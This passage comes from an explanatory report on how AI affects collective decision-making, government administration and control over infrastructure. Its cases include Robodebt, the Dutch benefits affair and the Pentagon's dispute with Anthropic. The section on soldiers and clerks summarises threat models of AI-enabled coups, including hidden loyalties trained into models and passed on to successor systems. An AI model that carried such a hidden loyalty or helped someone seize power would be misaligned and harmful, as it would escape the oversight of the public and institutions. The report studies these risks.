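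A group can agree without having deliberated well. A mediator that drafts every statement can favour one side through its wording, and a group that likes the result may not notice. Members can partly protect themselves by voting on the drafts, as they did in Tessler's study, or by having a rival company's system write some of the drafts.

### From changed minds to changed aims

None of these experiments shows that AI has changed what a society wants. For that to happen, many people would have to change their minds in the same direction, hold the new view against counterarguments, and vote or organise because of it. A parliament would then have to act. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the first step, people changing their minds, one conversation at a time.

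A 1.9-point shift after several months is small on its own. If a campaign got a tenth of the electorate to have such a conversation, the average view would move by about 0.2 points on a 100-point scale. That could matter in a very close referendum, but it would hardly change a country's goals. Rival campaigns would also use AI, and much of their influence might cancel out.

Two things could make the long-run effect larger. People may talk to a chatbot every day for years, and nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. Rival campaigns may also end up using models from the same few developers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a developer could then tilt the contest by deciding which positions its models will produce arguments for, even if both sides had equal access. If no popular model would produce arguments for nationalising AI companies, for example,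 supporters of that policy would have to rely on slower human advocates.

Influence over opinion has been concentrated before. Britain had only one television broadcaster until 1955, and its people still changed their governments. But they could argue about a programme with neighbours who had seen the same one. A chatbot talks to each person privately, so a slant across millions of conversations would be harder to notice.

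The residents of the coastal town might depend on AI in both ways at once. Before voting on the sea wall, many would ask a chatbot whether the forecast was sound. If the chatbot ran on the same model that had produced the forecast, it would probably judge the forecast sound, and it could give them 37 reasons in 15 minutes.

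## What happens to binding decisions when AI does the work of government?

Suppose the coastal town votes to move inland. Before the vote binds anyone, officials have to value the old houses, allocate new plots and evict the last residents who refuse to go. A resident who thinks the officials undervalued her house needs someone who can review the figure and change it. A binding decision therefore requires a procedure that people recognise, officials who carry it out, and a way to contest and reverse what they do.

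Without any change in procedure, AI can take over the officials' work and make it much harder to contest. The council would still vote, and the letters would still carry its crest. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) follows the political scientist Mark Bovens in dividing accountability into three parts: people can see what an institution did, make it justify itself, and impose consequences if it did badly. The resident's appeal would need at least the first two, and neither is possible if nobody in the town hall can explain the valuation.

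Rost writes mainly about superintelligent AI, which would understand its overseers far better than they understood it. But Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control to far less capable systems, as two rich democracies already have.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch state pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and later checks whether they were entitled to it. From 2013, the tax authority used a statistical model to score applications for risk, and officials reviewed the highest-scoring ones by hand. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model counted foreign nationality as a sign of risk and that the officials got no explanation of why an application had scored highly.

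The model was only one of the ways families got into trouble. Investigators also stopped payments to all the customers of childcare agencies they suspected of fraud. However a family came to their attention, officials read the law as all or nothing. If a signature was missing or the parents had not paid their full share of the bill, the authority could reclaim the whole year's allowance.

The authority reclaimed, offset or withheld more than €200,000 from one mother over eight benefit years, and only part of that was justified, according to De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*. It took some of the money from her housing and health benefits. From 2017 it also seized part of her wages, leaving her with €1,359 a month out of about €3,718 before tax.

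About 69,000 people applied for redress, and the state has recognised more than 43,000 of them as victims, according to the Dutch government's web page *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026).

Many people could have stopped it. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the benefits service, wrote a memo in 2017 saying the service had wronged one group of parents and should compensate them. Her managers set the memo aside. The national ombudsman also recommended compensating them that summer. Parents could appeal, but the highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019, so most lost. Members of parliament asked questions for years and got incomplete answers. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee blamed officials, ministers, lawmakers and judges, and the government resigned a month later.

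Reversing the decisions has taken longer than making them. Each recognised parent gets at least €30,000. The state has set aside €11.7 billion, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Alle aanmeldingen gedupeerden toeslagenschandaal beoordeeld*. That is about €270,000 for each recognised parent, although the money also covers children's compensation and debts. Parents who lost a house or a job can claim more, and over 20,000 had done so by June 2026, according to Officiële bekendmakingen, the state's publication service. One commission had a queue of 9,000 parents that would have taken another 15 years to clear, so the government asked them to choose a faster route (Rijksoverheid, *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes*, 2026). The faster routes are also behind, and the minister Sandra Palmen has to speed them up. One foundation settles about 300 claims a month but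 needs to settle 675 to meet the government's target of the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*.

### Robodebt

Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, ran from 2015 to 2019 and used even simpler software. People on benefits report their income every fortnight. The system took a person's annual income from the tax office, divided it by 26, and treated the result as her earnings for each fortnight. If that was more than she had reported, she had to explain the difference, and if she could not, the system raised a debt.

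Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year. For the other half she earns nothing and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. She reports all of this correctly, but the system uses her average income over the year, which is A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the system calculates that she should have received only A$50 a fortnight, and it bills her for 13 × A$450 = A$5,850. She owes nothing, but to prove it she has to find payslips that may be several years old.

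Staff had previously checked about 20,000 such mismatches a year, while the automated scheme reached about 20,000 a week. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion. They had been raised against about 433,000 people, about 381,000 of whom had paid something. Two mothers told the royal commission into the scheme that their sons had killed themselves after receiving debts.

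Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the law did not allow averaging of this kind, but the proposal to cabinet omitted this advice. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, saw that the debts were wrong and warned her superiors. From 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled several times that an average did not prove a debt. The department accepted these rulings for the people who had appealed but kept using averages for everyone else. It never took a case to a higher court, so there was no public ruling that would have ended the scheme.

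That took until November 2019, when the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court. It began refunds the next year. Repayment was much faster than in the Netherlands, partly because every bad debt contained the same mistake and a computer could find them all. The royal commission's 2023 report called the scheme "crude and cruel", and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

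Neither system was advanced AI, and neither acted against human instructions. The Dutch model was an ordinary statistical classifier, and Robodebt used simple division. The failures came from how people used the software, and a government could have done the same things with clerks, though probably not at 20,000 cases a week.

Still, both cases give reason to doubt that the usual checks would contain a more capable system. Rost argues that courts, audits and legislatures normally work as separate safeguards, but would start to fail together under a superintelligent authority because they all depend on people being able to understand what it does. In the Netherlands, several of them failed together for years over rules that any accountant could have understood. In Australia, the tribunal ruled correctly, but this made no difference to most of the people affected. An appeal can correct one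 person's case without changing the decision rule, so if software applies the rule to everyone, somebody has to be able to contest the rule itself.

### What governments have handed over since

Most documented uses of AI in government from 2025 and 2026 leave the final decision to a person. In 2025, a British tool called Consult sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, and its results were nearly identical to those of officials who had done the same work by hand. Sorting responses this way is useful and fairly harmless, since anyone can reread them.

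Other uses of AI come closer to making the decision. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that a member of the US government's cost-cutting team had used a language model to identify contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The model received only the first few pages of each contract. It valued about 1,100 of them at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000, and it flagged more than 2,000 for cancellation. The department said its staff reviewed the contracts before cancelling any.

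Since January 2026, Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, has been testing AI-assisted approval of certain treatments in six states. Only a licensed clinician can refuse approval. But the companies that run the reviews earn a share of the spending they prevent, so the clinician works for a firm that makes money when she agrees with a refusal.

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an avatar called Diella as the world's first AI minister. He said it would take charge of public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services, and make tenders "100% incorruptible". Diella had started that January as a chatbot on the government's services website.

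In law Diella is not a minister. The constitution requires ministers to be natural persons, and the decree that dealt with Diella made Rama himself responsible for its "establishment and functioning", according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). The procurement law, amended in 2024, does let AI help with four things. As Brojka (2026), in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania, a Roadmap for Balanced Innovation*, lists them, AI may:

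- support the drafting of requests for proposals;
- support electronic auctions and a running list of approved suppliers;
- freeze and unfreeze a tender automatically when somebody files a complaint;
- monitor whether suppliers keep to their contracts.

None of these is a power to award a contract, and the amendments don't mention Diella. Brojka understands that the state will buy a different system for the purpose. The amendments also don't say which institution is liable if the AI makes a mistake. The automatic freeze probably deserves more attention than the avatar, because it has a direct legal effect on the companies involved.

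A year after Albania announced Diella, its AI "minister", the head of the procurement agency said the project was "still in development", with the technical specifications only just drafted, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). The opposition has asked the Constitutional Court who is responsible for Diella's decisions. The Albanian Government explains on its website that the purchasing powers ministries gave up have gone to a Central Purchasing Operator, which is a human institution.

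The government plans to give AI a larger role in procurement than it has now. It aims to bring AI into procurement by the following autumn (Media and Information Agency, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*). Rama has promised that Diella will supervise the drafting of specifications and the evaluation of bids, while humans will still make the decisions (speech in Media and Information Agency, *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar, më shumë transparencë*). He has also announced a second system, Gjoni, and said that losing bidders will be able to check every page by hand, according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*. If bidders can really do this, their checks would be a better safeguard than either AI system.

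Rama argues for Diella on the grounds that software takes no bribes, but the people who build and run it can. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at AKSHI, the agency that developed Diella, of rigging other tenders for a criminal group, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The article adds that the accusations do not cover Diella's own development and that nobody had been indicted by August 2026. Kayser-Bril, in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, warns that a system nobody can audit would make collusion safer, because an official could favour a bidder by altering the code or the training data without leaving a trace. Brojka adds that even without any new crime, a model trained on past tenders decided by corrupt officials would learn to favour the same companies.

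### Can an official overrule the machine?

Governments usually answer such worries by promising that a human will make the final decision. Whether this helps depends on how the human uses the AI's advice.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. Linda Skitka and colleagues demonstrated it in 1999 with students on a simulated flight task. When the automated aid failed to mention an event, students who had the aid noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one, although both groups had the same working instruments. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) also found the bias in professionals, in an experiment where 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Very experienced radiologists got 82% right when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For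 inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

The evidence from government is more mixed. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, and did not find that people followed an algorithm's prediction more than the same prediction from a human expert. In one experiment, people were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whatever its source. The civil servants were not, and the researchers suspect that news coverage of the benefits affair had put them on guard. These results are mildly encouraging, but the comparison can't rule out that people defer too much to both algorithms and experts.

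Language models add a new difficulty because their mistakes come with fluent explanations. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested this in 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with a chatbot's advice available. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73%, compared with 85% for the others. The trial was small and the cases were artificial, but the doctors were trained and knew that chatbots make mistakes.

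Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that people relied less on bad AI advice if they had to make their own decision first or wait before seeing the AI's. But participants liked these designs least, and officials with a backlog would probably dislike them even more.

Even an alert reviewer can add more errors than she corrects. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 20 wrong. An official catches half of those errors but also overturns 2% of the correct decisions. She fixes 10 errors and makes about 20 new ones, so her review leaves about 30 wrong decisions instead of 20. A manager who saw these figures would tell her to stop overriding the system, and would be right if accuracy were all that mattered.

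Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. It concludes that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require, and that the policies do harm by making faulty systems look acceptable and shifting blame for their errors onto the officials who oversee them. Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm suits the decision, produce evidence that the proposed kind of oversight works, and submit both for public review before the system starts.

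Green's proposal would have caught Robodebt, whose central assumption would not have survived even brief public scrutiny. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose model that the supplier updates every few months. It also needs somebody inside government who can judge the evidence, and a department that has let its caseworkers go may not have that person.

### When the score is the decision

European law has tried to stop organisations from disguising automated decisions as human ones by having a person sign them. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects.

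SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave only a general answer and argued that it just supplied the score, while the lender made the decision. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court reasoned that the law would otherwise have a gap, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency would not count as having made a decision. In a second case, in February 2025, the Court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data to reach the result.

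This is a good test for binding decisions because it depends on what determined the outcome, not on who signed. Its weak point is the word "strongly". An official who follows the system 99 times in 100 might be rubber-stamping, or might have checked every case and agreed with a good system. The ruling may also not cover a score that only selects people for investigation, as the Dutch model did, since an investigation alone may not count as a serious enough effect.

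Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that human reviewers can understand their limits, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Reviewers must also remain aware of automation bias. For most systems that identify people by their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

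The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding who gets public benefits, policing, border control and assistance to judges. Public procurement is not on the list, and Brojka notes that even a listed system can be exempt if it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares work for a person to review. The exemption for preparatory work relies heavily on that review. DW therefore overstates the rule when it writes that a human must sign off every algorithm that influences public administration in the EU.

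These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law in force since July has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Governments are therefore building systems before the duties apply, and will have to add a working override to software their offices already rely on.

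Article 14 of the EU AI Act would have given the Dutch officials a reason for each high risk score, but it would not have changed the rule that a missing signature cost a family a year's childcare allowance, because that rule came from legislators and judges.

### Soldiers and clerks who refuse

Officials can refuse as well as check for mistakes. In Leipzig on 9 October 1989, some 70,000 people marched against the East German government, and the police and soldiers waiting for them held back. Within a month the Berlin Wall was open. Refusal in an office is less dramatic. Palmen lost the argument, but years later her memo helped to show what the managers had known.

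Anyone who wants to seize power, or to keep it illegally, has so far needed the cooperation of many people, any of whom might refuse or expose the plan. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check, and they describe three ways it could happen. The head of a state or company could replace soldiers and staff with AI systems that obey him or her personally. Someone at an AI developer could train a hidden loyalty into a model that the army and ministries later adopt, and that model might pass the loyalty on when it helps to build its successors. Or a small group could have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and weapons design.

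Nobody has done any of this, and the argument assumes more capable hardware than exists today. Drones still need people to arm, fuel and repair them, and soldiers would be alarmed if a general began replacing them with machines. Davidson and colleagues reply that full automation isn't necessary, since a few battalions have been enough for past coups when the rest of the army stayed out. That is true, but those coups depended on persuading the rest of the army to stay out, and it isn't obvious that robots would make this easier.

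Human refusal also does not always stop an order from being carried out. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army court-martialled him, and his troops went in under other officers. An AI system would be a stronger check than a few brave generals if every copy always refused unlawful orders. Davidson and colleagues want something like this: systems that follow the law rather than their chief, outside audits for hidden loyalties, and military AI from several competing developers.

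Somebody has to decide in advance which orders an AI will treat as unlawful, and whoever controls its training can change that decision. Conscripts' consciences are unpredictable, which makes it harder for officers to command them but also prevents any single person from overriding every soldier's conscience at once.

AI may replace government clerks before it replaces soldiers. Suppose a president wants the tax office to audit everyone who gave money to the opposition. He needs hundreds of human inspectors to open the files, and one of them will probably call a journalist. If an AI system did the inspectors' work, he might need only the person who sets its selection rules. This work doesn't require robots, and the technology is already close to good enough.

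### Carrying out what voters chose

Officials can also refuse to do what a democracy has lawfully decided. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas defied the federal courts by using the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a school in Little Rock. President Eisenhower took command of the Guard and sent in paratroopers, and the students went to class. The courts' decision was carried out because the soldiers obeyed the president. A people that wants its decisions carried out needs officials who do not always feel free to ignore them.

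Far more often, decisions fail because nobody has the time to carry them out. In Britain, about a third of the pensioners entitled to Pension Credit, a top-up for those on low incomes, don't receive it. Parliament voted them the money, and a system that compared tax and pension records could find many of them and fill in the forms. This would use data-matching like Robodebt's, but to help claimants. Errors would also be easier to correct, as long as the state didn't later try to recover the money.

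AI can also help monitor officials. Brojka describes Alice, a Brazilian system that checks tenders for signs of fraud, and an early-warning system for corrupt tenders that Spanish academics and citizens built for themselves. Both systems leave the award to people and give outsiders a better chance of contesting it, roughly the reverse of the original plan for Diella.

The best evidence that automated monitoring can make a law more effective comes from the Amazon, where Brazil has used satellite images since 2004 to alert inspectors to illegal clearing. Juliano Assunção, Clarissa Gandour and Romero Rocha (2023) used cloud cover, which blocks the satellite's view, to measure the effect of this monitoring. Although the same law applied everywhere, inspectors issued fewer fines where clouds had hidden the forest, and more forest was lost there the following year.

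The satellite kept producing alerts after Jair Bolsonaro became president in 2019, but his government issued fewer fines, and forest clearing rose. He had won an election, but Congress had not repealed the forest law, so Brazilians could reasonably disagree about whether the election or the law expressed their decision. An AI system that issued the fines by itself would have continued to enforce the law until the president's appointees turned it off.

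## Who controls the infrastructure and supply chains a society depends on?

Brazil's forest alerts originally relied on images from a NASA satellite. The Brazilian state could ban clearing and fine violators, but it could not have kept the satellite's camera running if NASA had switched it off. The owner of a resource, the body with legal power over it and those able to operate it can be three different parties. A society that wants its electricity, food and computing systems to serve its own goals needs somebody who can operate them on its behalf, whoever owns them.

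### Legal and operational control

Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, distinguishes between legal and operational sovereignty over infrastructure. Legal sovereignty covers jurisdiction, compliance and formal ownership. Operational sovereignty is the ability to see what a system is doing, decide how to respond, check the decision and carry it out within physical limits. For example, once a rack of AI chips draws more than about 20 to 30 kilowatts, air can no longer cool it, so the operator needs liquid cooling and may then need a water permit.

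Suppose a government builds an AI data centre in its capital. It owns the building and the chips, its courts have jurisdiction, and no data leaves the country. But only the foreign chip maker can update the software that runs the chips, and only a foreign contractor has spare parts for the cooling system. The AI model belongs to a foreign developer and needs an electronic key that the developer renews every month. If the developer stops renewing the key, the government will still own the data centre but will be unable to run the model.

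Changing suppliers is possible but slow. *Who Can Change Course?* says that a public service leaving a cloud provider must rewrite its applications for a different interface, move its data, replace the tools that check users' identities, rebuild any customised models and retrain its staff. New America's *Re-Coding Agency* (2025) warns that Nvidia and its Chinese competitor Huawei sell national computing projects as independence while tying buyers to the companies' proprietary systems. The warning is fair, but some kinds of dependence are much more urgent than others.

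| What a foreign supplier withholds | Effect that day | Effect a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | None, because installed chips keep working | The owner can't expand or replace broken chips |
| Cloud services | Everything hosted there can stop | Services work again only if somebody has moved them |
| Models | A hosted model stops, but a downloaded copy keeps running | The copy has fallen behind newer models |
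| Imported electricity or fuel | Batteries, generators or fuel stocks take over | The data centre runs only if there is another source |

### Chips, cloud, models and energy

Chips are the most concentrated layer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced ones. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips and, according to the research firm TrendForce, took about 70% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in 2025. Nvidia designs most of the chips used for AI, although Google and Amazon design their own.

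Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had a little over 60% of the world cloud computing market at the end of 2025, according to Synergy Research Group. Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu at Oxford found in 2025 that only 32 countries had specialised AI data centres, and that American and Chinese companies ran more than 90% of the ones that other organisations used.

A foreign technology supplier can disrupt a company that is operating lawfully in its own country. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil company that is partly owned by Russia's Rosneft and has about 8% of India's refining capacity. Microsoft was applying sanctions that the EU had just imposed on Nayara, although India had not sanctioned the company. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

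Few countries produce leading AI models. Stanford's AI Index counted 40 notable models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. But some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and a government with enough chips can run its copy for as long as it likes. This makes models easier to replace than chips, at least for work that doesn't need the newest model.

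Energy is the most local layer. Data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency, with 45% of that in the United States and 25% in China. Cruzes notes that some AI work can move to wherever there is power, but training a large model is harder to move because thousands of chips have to work in step. A region with a weak grid might therefore be able to analyse data overnight but not train its own model.

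### How a central position becomes leverage

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) how such concentration gives some states power over others. Networks tend to grow around a few hubs because newcomers gain most by connecting to whoever already has the most connections, so power can concentrate at the hubs without anyone planning it. For example, banks joined the payment-messaging service SWIFT because other banks were already on it.

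A state with legal power over a network hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained data from SWIFT, the messaging network banks use for international payments, to trace terrorist money. In 2012 the EU made SWIFT, which is based in Belgium, disconnect Iranian banks.

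The state also needs laws and agencies that let it use the hub in this way, so having a large company on its territory is not enough. The leverage may not last, because each use gives other countries more reason to build an alternative, though building one for advanced chips could take a decade or more.

Farrell and Newman mainly explain how states use hubs that companies run. In AI, the company running the hub may also use it for its own purposes. In each dispute, it therefore helps to ask who could refuse to deal with whom, and how soon the side refused could manage without the other.

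### France against Apple and Google

In spring 2020, governments wanted phone apps that would warn people who had been near somebody with Covid-19. The apps relied on Bluetooth, but Apple and Google did not let apps send Bluetooth signals while closed. The companies then offered a tool that lifted this restriction, but only for apps that kept the records on people's phones. Roberts (2024) recounts that Germany and the United Kingdom eventually accepted this design, while France rejected it because its health authorities wanted more access to the data.

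France rejected the companies' design, but Apple refused a French minister's request to change the iPhone. France launched its own app in June. In the first three weeks, about 1.9 million people downloaded it, and it warned 14 of them. The low number of infections that summer probably explains part of why it warned so few, and a later version was much more popular. Britain had also tested its own design, which detected only 4% of nearby iPhones.

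The companies kept this power after the apps were running. In April 2021 they blocked an update to the app for England and Wales because it would have let users share the places they had visited, which broke the terms Britain had accepted.

Roberts argues that control needs to be legitimate as well as beneficial, and that legitimacy requires some form of consent from the people affected. On this view, the companies' control was not legitimate just because they arguably protected people's privacy better than the French state would have. French voters had no say in who set Apple's Bluetooth policy, though they could remove a health minister. Roberts calls such companies "quasi-sovereigns" because they have a great deal of control but weak authority.

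### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX switched on Starlink, its satellite internet service, in Ukraine within days of the Russian invasion in 2022, and the Ukrainian army came to rely on it. That September, Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, refused a request to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Reuters reported in 2025 that he had also ordered Starlink shut off in parts of southern Ukraine during a counteroffensive in autumn 2022, leaving some troops without communications. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

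Ukraine had legal authority over its own territory and owned many of the Starlink terminals used there, but SpaceX decided where they worked. Ukraine had little leverage over the company because no other network offered anything comparable. The US government had more, as SpaceX's regulator and a major customer, and from 2023 it paid for some of Ukraine's service under a Pentagon contract. Such a contract gives a government more say over the service, but it partly replaced Ukraine's dependence on a company with dependence on an ally.

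SpaceX has used the same control in Ukraine's favour. In February 2026 it worked with the Ukrainian government to limit service to approved terminals, which cut off many that Russian troops had been using.

### The Pentagon against Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

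On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree or he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) points out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth labelled it a supply chain risk under two separate laws.

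The Department could refuse to buy Claude and could bar its contractors from using it on Department work. Anthropic could refuse to sign, but had much less power over the copies already in use. The California court found that Anthropic's restrictions were purely contractual, that the company had no technical way to enforce them, and that it could not directly see how the Department used the model.

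Hegseth said that the Department had many other vendors, so Claude was not a chokepoint like ASML's machines. But it was hard to remove quickly, even with other vendors available. The Department allowed up to 180 days for the removal, and The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a Washington Post report that the military kept using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran.

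The courts have ruled differently under the two laws. On 27 August the California court set aside one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that a supplier can be a risk under the second law without bad motive. It reasoned that Anthropic shaped each new version through training, even if it could not alter a deployed copy, and that the Department could not use systems that "remain trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same pressure.

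*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it. The Department's ban stands for now, but it does not apply to the rest of the federal government.

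Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank aligned with the Trump administration, that the military faces operational uncertainty if a vendor it relies on keeps control over lawful uses of its product. The government's side has a serious argument here, because an elected government should not normally need a contractor's permission for a lawful operation. But 17 former national security officials told the appeals court that no company could keep its safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could get the company blacklisted, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

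Neither side is an ideal guardian of the public's interests. Voters did not choose Anthropic's terms, one of which concerned surveillance of the voters themselves. Anthropic argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. If so, "all lawful uses" would allow a lot that no legislature has considered. Congress could settle the matter by passing a law. Until it does, a contract between a company and a ministry sets some of the rules that a statute would set.

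### OpenAI against Cursor

Companies can also refuse to supply each other. Cursor is a popular programming tool that lets users choose between models from several developers. After SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI announced in August 2026, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, that it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor. It proposed a cut-off date of 12 November, about eleven weeks later.

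Cursor could not force OpenAI to keep supplying it with models. But it could offer its users other models, including those of its new owner, SpaceX, so the loss was probably more of a commercial problem than an emergency. SpaceX, which had the power to refuse service in Ukraine, was now affected by another company's refusal. Unlike a soldier whose terminal stops working, Cursor had substitutes and several weeks' notice.

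A government that used Cursor to maintain its tax software would have had no say in either company's decision. It would have had to find out on OpenAI's proposed timetable whether its code worked as well with a different model.

### What AI does in logistics

In the movement of goods and power, AI mostly forecasts and schedules, and operates machinery in some places.

- **Ports.** PSA, which runs Singapore's container port, uses driverless vehicles to move containers at its new Tuas terminal. Software assigns their routes. PSA plans for the site to handle 65 million standard containers a year when it is complete in the 2040s.
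- **Power grids.** Britain's National Energy System Operator has worked with the non-profit Open Climate Fix on machine-learning forecasts of solar output. Engineers in the control room still decide how to balance the grid. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states, announced in 2025 that it would use AI from Google to help process applications from new power plants.
- **Freight.** Aurora began running trucks without drivers between Dallas and Houston in 2025. Amazon says that an AI model called DeepFleet coordinates the robots in its warehouses, of which it has more than a million, and makes their journeys about 10% faster.
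- **Food.** Walmart has described an AI system that predicts what each store will sell and where to put the stock. It can ignore one-off events such as a freak storm, so that they do not distort the next year's orders.

These accounts come from the operators, who naturally emphasise what works. They also show that people could take over much more easily in some systems than in others. If the solar forecast failed, engineers could go back to a cruder one and keep more power stations in reserve, which would cost money but maintain the electricity supply. A terminal designed for driverless vehicles might have no drivers to call in, and perhaps no vehicles with cabs.

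In November 2024 criminals attacked Blue Yonder, a company that sells AI-based planning and warehouse software to retailers. The British supermarket Morrisons switched to a backup process for fresh food, but deliveries to its shops still suffered. The attackers could disrupt deliveries without breaching Morrisons' own systems because the supermarket relied on Blue Yonder's.

### Ten days at Maersk

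The best-documented test of falling back on manual work in logistics was a cyberattack that did not involve AI. On 27 June 2017, malware called NotPetya, hidden in regular updates to a Ukrainian company's accounting software, spread around the world. The US and British governments identified the attackers as the Russian military. The attack disabled most of the computers at Maersk, the Danish group that then carried nearly a fifth of the world's containers.

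Ships could still sail because NotPetya had not affected their systems, but terminal staff could no longer tell what was in the containers or where they should go. Andy Greenberg's account in Wired describes lorries queuing for miles outside a terminal in New Jersey. Staff took bookings by WhatsApp and private email and tracked cargo with spreadsheets and paper.

Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said the following January that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days while handling about 80% of its normal volume. The attack cost Maersk between $250 million and $300 million.

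People with phones and paper kept most of Maersk's global shipping business moving, which is encouraging. But they could do this because they had done the same work the week before and knew whom to call. They could not rebuild the network from memory. Maersk had lost all but one copy of the data that controlled access to it, and that copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected the computer holding it before the malware arrived.

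How much a partial fallback helps depends on how much stock there is. Suppose a region keeps *s* days' worth of food and can maintain a fraction *f* of its normal deliveries by hand. If people eat as usual, the stock lasts

*T* = *s* / (1 − *f*)

days. With three days of stock and deliveries at 80%, as Maersk managed, it lasts 15 days, which is long enough for a ten-day repair. If deliveries fall to 30%, it runs out in a little over four. Rationing would extend both figures, but somebody would have to organise it.

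An AI failure could be harder to repair than Maersk's, because Maersk owned its computers and could reinstall the software. A port that rented its scheduling model from a developer would have no copy to reinstall, and would have to wait for the developer or find another model. If nobody had planned a ship's loading by hand for ten years, the port would also handle far less than 80% of its normal volume on the first day.

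### Export rules and grid connections

Governments can also refuse access, and in AI their strongest means of doing so is control over physical goods such as chips. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The rules also cover many chips made abroad, on the grounds that the factories use American technology. Srivastava and Bullock treat such export controls as an example of weaponised interdependence. The controls fit Farrell and Newman's account well, because the US government has both legal power over the hub and agencies able to use that power.

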